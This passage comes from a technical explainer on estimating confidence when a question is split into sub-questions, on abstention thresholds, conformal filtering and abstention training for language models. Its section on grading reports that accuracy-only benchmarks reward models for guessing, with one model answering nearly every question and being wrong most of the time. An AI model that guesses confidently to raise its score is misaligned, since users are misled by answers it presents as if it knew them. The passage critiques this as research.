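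The simplest rule is to abstain if any part fails. The designer chooses the cut-off for failing. With a cut-off of 0.8, all four parts pass and the system answers, while with 0.95 they all fail and it abstains.

Multiplying the four confidences gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66. This is the chance that all four sub-answers are right if their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. It is also the right figure if each 0.9 is the chance that a sub-answer is right when all the earlier ones are right.

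Taking the lowest confidence gives 0.9. That is the chance that all four answers are right only if the model always gets either all of them right or all of them wrong.

Each of the four sub-answers is wrong 10% of the time, so the chance that all four are right is between 60% and 90%, depending on how often the errors coincide. It is 60% if they never coincide, because at least one sub-answer is then wrong 40% of the time, and 90% if they always do. Real errors probably overlap to some extent, because a model that knows little about Korean cinema may fail on more than one question about it. The true figure would then be somewhat above the product of the four probabilities.

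The product also depends on how finely the system splits the question. If it asked for the director's country of birth in one step, there would be three sub-questions and a product of 0.73. With ten sub-questions at 0.9 each, the product falls to 0.35, while the lowest confidence is still 0.9. Unnecessary steps therefore lower the product, but the lowest confidence doesn't reflect that a longer chain has more steps that could go wrong.

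Raghu and colleagues mention that researchers also summarize confidence in systems that work in steps by averaging it across the steps or by using the confidence of the last step. The average can hide a bad step, just as it can hide a doubtful word, and the last step can have high confidence even after an early mistake.

### Passing probabilities along the dependencies

The fourth rule keeps track of the alternatives at each step. The system asks each sub-question several times and records how often each answer appears. It then asks the next sub-question once for every answer that the previous step produced. With invented counts out of ten, the results for the *Parasite* question might be:

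| Sub-question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who directed *Parasite*? | Bong Joon-ho 9, Park Chan-wook 1 |
| Where was Bong Joon-ho born? | Daegu 9, Seoul 1 |
| Where was Park Chan-wook born? | Seoul 10 |
| Which country is Daegu in? | South Korea 9, Japan 1 |
| Which country is Seoul in? | South Korea 10 |
| What is the capital of South Korea? | Seoul 9, Busan 1 |
| What is the capital of Japan? | Tokyo 10 |

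The route through Bong and Daegu has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The remaining 0.19 leads to Seoul as the birthplace, either because the model was wrong about Bong's birthplace or because it named Park. The probability of South Korea is then 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 = 0.919, and the probability of Seoul as the final answer is 0.919 × 0.9 ≈ 0.83.

This is well above the product because the product measures the chance that every step is right, and the final answer can be right even when a step is wrong. For example, Park was also born in South Korea, so naming the wrong director still leads to the right capital.

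However, 0.83 is only how often the model would arrive at "Seoul", and the calculation would still treat a false fact as certain if the model had learned it firmly.

### How false alarms add up

If the system abstains whenever any check fails, it can block many questions that the model would answer correctly when a request needs many checks. Suppose there are six checks, each with a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a sound question that the model would answer correctly. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of having none is 0.95⁶ = 0.74, so the system blocks 26% of these questions. The share would be 5% if all six checks raised false alarms on the same questions, and 30% if no two checks ever raised one on the same question.

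To keep the total false alarm rate at 5% with six independent checks, each check's rate could be only about 0.85%. Lowering the rate that far would also make the checks miss more real errors. Even 5% per check may be optimistic for some checks, since Gemini 3 Flash rejected 26% of the true presuppositions even in the artificial question set. Six independent checks with that rate would block 84% of sound questions.

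A designer can reduce unnecessary abstentions by running only the checks that the answer depends on, and by letting a doubtful result lower the combined confidence instead of stopping the answer. The system then needs a threshold for how much confidence is enough to answer.

### How sure is sure enough?

The answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, express this as a scoring rule. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If p is the chance that the answer is right, then answering earns on average

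p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Abstaining earns zero, so answering is better when its expected score is positive. Multiplying that condition by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t, so the system should answer only when its confidence exceeds t.

A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of one point, as in Artificial Analysis's net score. A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to three points and 0.9 to nine. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of two points for 0.75, but its own formula gives three.)

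At t = 0.75, the rules disagree about the *Parasite* question:

| Rule | Combined confidence | Decision | Average score if the confidence is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain if any part is below 0.75 | None | Answer | Unknown |
| Product | 0.66 | Abstain | −0.38 for answering |
| Lowest confidence | 0.90 | Answer | +0.60 |
| Probabilities passed along the dependencies | 0.83 | Answer | +0.31 |

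The range from 0.6 to 0.9 contains the threshold, so the four confidences alone can't determine whether the system should answer. If each confidence were slightly higher, at 0.94, the chance that all four sub-answers are right would be at least 0.76, and the system would answer under every rule. A designer could therefore calculate both ends of the range first. If the lower end exceeds the threshold, the system can answer. It needs a finer method only if the threshold falls inside the range.

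The penalty can also change which system is better. If Artificial Analysis deducted three points for a wrong answer instead of one, Gemini 4 Carbon's score would fall from 54 to about 44, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46 to about 2. On MuSiQue, abstaining when the direct and assembled answers disagreed raised GPT-5.1's net score to 26. With a penalty of three, its score would be about −12, which is worse than always abstaining.

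### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. This is the scoring rule with t = 0, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right beats "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an invented answer above an abstention.

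Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so a version that guesses can score higher than an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

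Models also produce errors before anyone grades them. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained to predict text can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by checking whether it gives each statement enough probability. Where there is no pattern to learn, as with people's birthdays, this classifier makes many mistakes. The model's rate of generating errors must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage of training. A model can't work out the name of Tobermory's first postmaster from a pattern either.

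In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tried this on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

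The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so never answering would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. A system therefore needs to enforce the threshold rather than only state it in the prompt.

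Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. Without a stated penalty, the check reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. Under the open rubric, it raised every model's score at every penalty. When the penalty was zero, the instructions ruled out abstaining, so the model chose the better of its two answers.

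### Does passing probabilities along help?

Liu and colleagues tested the fourth rule in the second stage of their study. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the MuSiQue questions with their paragraphs and the correct sub-questions and links between them. The model answered each sub-question ten times for every combination of earlier answers, and a program passed the probabilities along the links. They mainly compared this method with self-consistency over ten written solutions to the whole question.

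The two methods gave about the same number of right answers (56.8% and 57.2%), but the probabilities passed along the links separated right answers from wrong ones better than self-consistency did (AUROC 0.795 against 0.766, p = 0.017). The practical gain was small. If the system answered only the 30% of questions with the highest confidence scores, 84.7% of its answers would be right, compared with 83.9% for self-consistency. The advantage grew to 2.4 percentage points when it answered half the questions.

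The method was less well calibrated than self-consistency, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.206 against 0.161. On 11% of all questions, it gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.9. Poor calibration matters for a threshold such as 0.75 because the threshold depends on the confidence value itself, not on how answers rank by confidence.

Much of the overconfidence came from the small samples. If an answer appears ten times out of ten, the program gives every alternative a probability of zero. Liu and colleagues added one imaginary count to each possible answer, which lowered the gap to 0.147 and the share of highly confident errors to 7%. AUROC hardly changed, at 0.790. They did not report a similar correction for self-consistency, so comparing it with the corrected results is not quite fair.

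The advantage also depended on the length of the chain. On four-hop questions, the method got 39.3% right, compared with 50.4% for self-consistency. Its AUROC was also slightly lower (0.752 against 0.780), though the AUROC difference could be due to chance. A system most needs a good way to combine results on these longer questions, where errors in early steps had more later steps to affect.

The results for another model and another question set are less encouraging still. The table gives AUROC.

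| Model and question set | Self-consistency | Probabilities passed along |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, MuSiQue | 0.766 | 0.795 |
| Qwen3-32B, MuSiQue | 0.776 | 0.756 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.715 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.723 | 0.611 |

The method performed best in only one of the four cases, even though it used more computing. On MuSiQue, it had Llama generate an average of 41 answers per question, compared with ten for self-consistency.

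A real system would also have to find the links itself. Liu and colleagues replaced the correct links with ones that Llama had generated and looked at 446 questions where the generated links formed a usable structure but contained a mistake. The overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.657 to 0.599, and AUROC fell from 0.755 to 0.738. The sub-questions were still correct in this test, so scores would probably fall further in a complete system.

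Simpler uses of the decomposition didn't help either. Showing the model the correct sub-questions gave an AUROC of 0.770, and showing it the links between them as well gave 0.764, both about the same as self-consistency. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number did worse, at 0.686.

One advantage of the method over self-consistency is that it gives a confidence for every step. These confidences had an AUROC of 0.744 for telling right sub-answers from wrong ones. For questions with a wrong final answer, Liu and colleagues also identified the first sub-answer that was wrong even though everything it depended on was right. In 70% of these failures, that sub-answer had the lowest confidence of all the intermediate steps. Each question has so few steps that picking one at random would also succeed fairly often, which makes the 70% less impressive. Still, a system could use the step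 with the lowest confidence to decide what to search for first, or what to tell the user it doesn't know.

### Answering in part

A system that knows which part failed can fit its reply to the failure:

| What went wrong | A useful reply |
|---|---|
| A false assumption | "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, not three." |
| An assumption the system can't verify | "I can't confirm that Tobermory had its own postmaster at that time." |
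| A missing input | "The dose depends on the dog's weight. How much does it weigh?" |
| Two readings | "Germany, if you mean the six founders of the 1950s. Denmark, if you mean the twelve members of 1993." |
| A fact the model doesn't know | "I don't know who the first postmaster was, so I can't say where he or she was born." |

A combined confidence should reflect only failures of the last kind. If the dog's weight is missing, high confidence in the other sub-answers doesn't make a dose correct. It therefore makes sense to check first whether a request is ill-posed, and to combine confidences only if it isn't.

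A partial answer also has to leave out whatever depends on the failed part. If the model is unsure where Bong Joon-ho was born, it can still name him as the director, but it has to omit the country and its capital. If the question is about the political parties represented in both New York and Pennsylvania and the model can answer only for New York, it can list the New York parties and say that it couldn't check Pennsylvania.

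### What a statistical guarantee covers

In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) developed a way to produce such partial answers while limiting how often they contain an error. They started from a model's written solution instead of a list of sub-questions, but the principle is the same. GPT-4 split each solution into separate claims, and GPT-4o listed which claims depended on which.

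Each claim gets a risk score based on how rarely it appears in five other solutions to the same problem. The system removes every claim whose risk exceeds a limit and every claim that depends on a removed one. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto judged each claim separately. In one problem about points on a straight line, it deleted the second of two expressions for the slope but kept the next step, "Setting these equal", which no longer made sense.

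The limit comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses examples with known results. Suppose a designer has 99 solutions that people have checked and wants at most 10% of filtered answers to contain an error. For each solution, the designer finds how high the limit can go before a wrong or unsupported claim gets through. The designer then sets the final limit low enough that at least 90 of the 99 filtered solutions contain no errors. If a new problem is of the same kind as the 99, its solution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking by how high the limit can go, so its filtered answer has at most a 10% chance of containing an error.

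This guarantee holds even if the model's list of dependencies is poor, as long as people judged the filtered solutions correctly. Bad dependencies make the system remove more than it needs to, or force a stricter limit. But the guarantee has three important restrictions:

- It is an average over all questions. A system could meet the 10% limit overall and still have errors in 30% of its answers on a difficult topic.
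- It applies only if new questions resemble the checked ones. A limit set on school algebra guarantees nothing about medicine.
- It limits errors and does not promise an answer. An empty reply contains no error, so a system could meet any limit by removing everything.

The filter's usefulness therefore depends on how much of the answer it keeps. On competition maths problems, Rubin-Toles and colleagues kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of the filtered solutions were free of errors, and nearly 90% of the claims when 85% were. However, with the limit on solutions containing errors set at 10%, only 64% of the error-free solutions included a correct final answer. The rest left out the answer the user had asked for.

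Such a fragment can still help the model. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the model its filtered solutions and asked it to fill in the gaps. Its error rate fell from 28% to about 11%, compared with about 17% when they had filtered the claims without considering which ones depended on others.

The approach suits some tasks better than others. GPT-4o had trouble listing the dependencies in long solutions, and its lists for short biographies were nonsensical because most facts in a biography don't follow from one another. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the same definition of dependency to scientific text and uses lists written by Claude. Dependencies are usually clearer in multi-hop questions than in biographies, but a designer would have to collect checked examples and set a new limit.

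### Controlling abstention without sub-questions

A designer can also skip the sub-questions and apply a threshold to the model's confidence in its whole answer. Zhang and colleagues call their version "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They first train the model only to answer correctly. A separate program then estimates how likely each answer is to be right and withholds those below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system withhold more answers, without further training.

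The main alternative is to train the model itself to abstain. TruthRL, for example, gives the model +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed reward, r, for abstaining. By the same reasoning as for Kalai and colleagues' rule, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. Setting r to −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore produce three very different models, with thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

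Training taught the models to abstain, but changing the reward had little effect on how often they did. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B answered 79% of questions after training with the lowest reward, 78% with the middle one and 77% with the highest. The share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three question sets.

Another option is to train a model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes such a method. It also notes that an earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds.

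Zhang and colleagues compared their method with three kinds of abstention training at the same coverage, using a probe of the model's internal activity to estimate confidence. On average, the share of its answers that were wrong was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, 8.1 lower than with R-Tuning and 9.4 lower than with UCPO. The lead over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was about five points. On the two other models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on average. When the method used semantic entropy instead, which doesn't require access to internal activity, it was about level with TruthRL overall.

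Most of the benefit of abstention training came from better answers. Before any accuracy training, withholding answers based on semantic entropy had a precision of 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL still gave fewer wrong answers because its training had also improved the answers. Training for accuracy alone also improves answers, and it lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons at equal coverage.

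This is a demanding standard for sub-question methods. The probe adds very little computing to each answer, and the threshold is easy to adjust. But it has been shown to work only for closed-book factual questions and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a single confidence score for the whole answer can't be used to distinguish a missing input from a forgotten fact. Zhang and colleagues did not test sub-questions, but their second step accepts any confidence estimate. A designer could give it the combined confidence from a decomposition and compare the resulting error rate with the probe's at the same coverage. If the error rates were equal, sub-questions would be worth using only where the user benefits from knowing which part failed.
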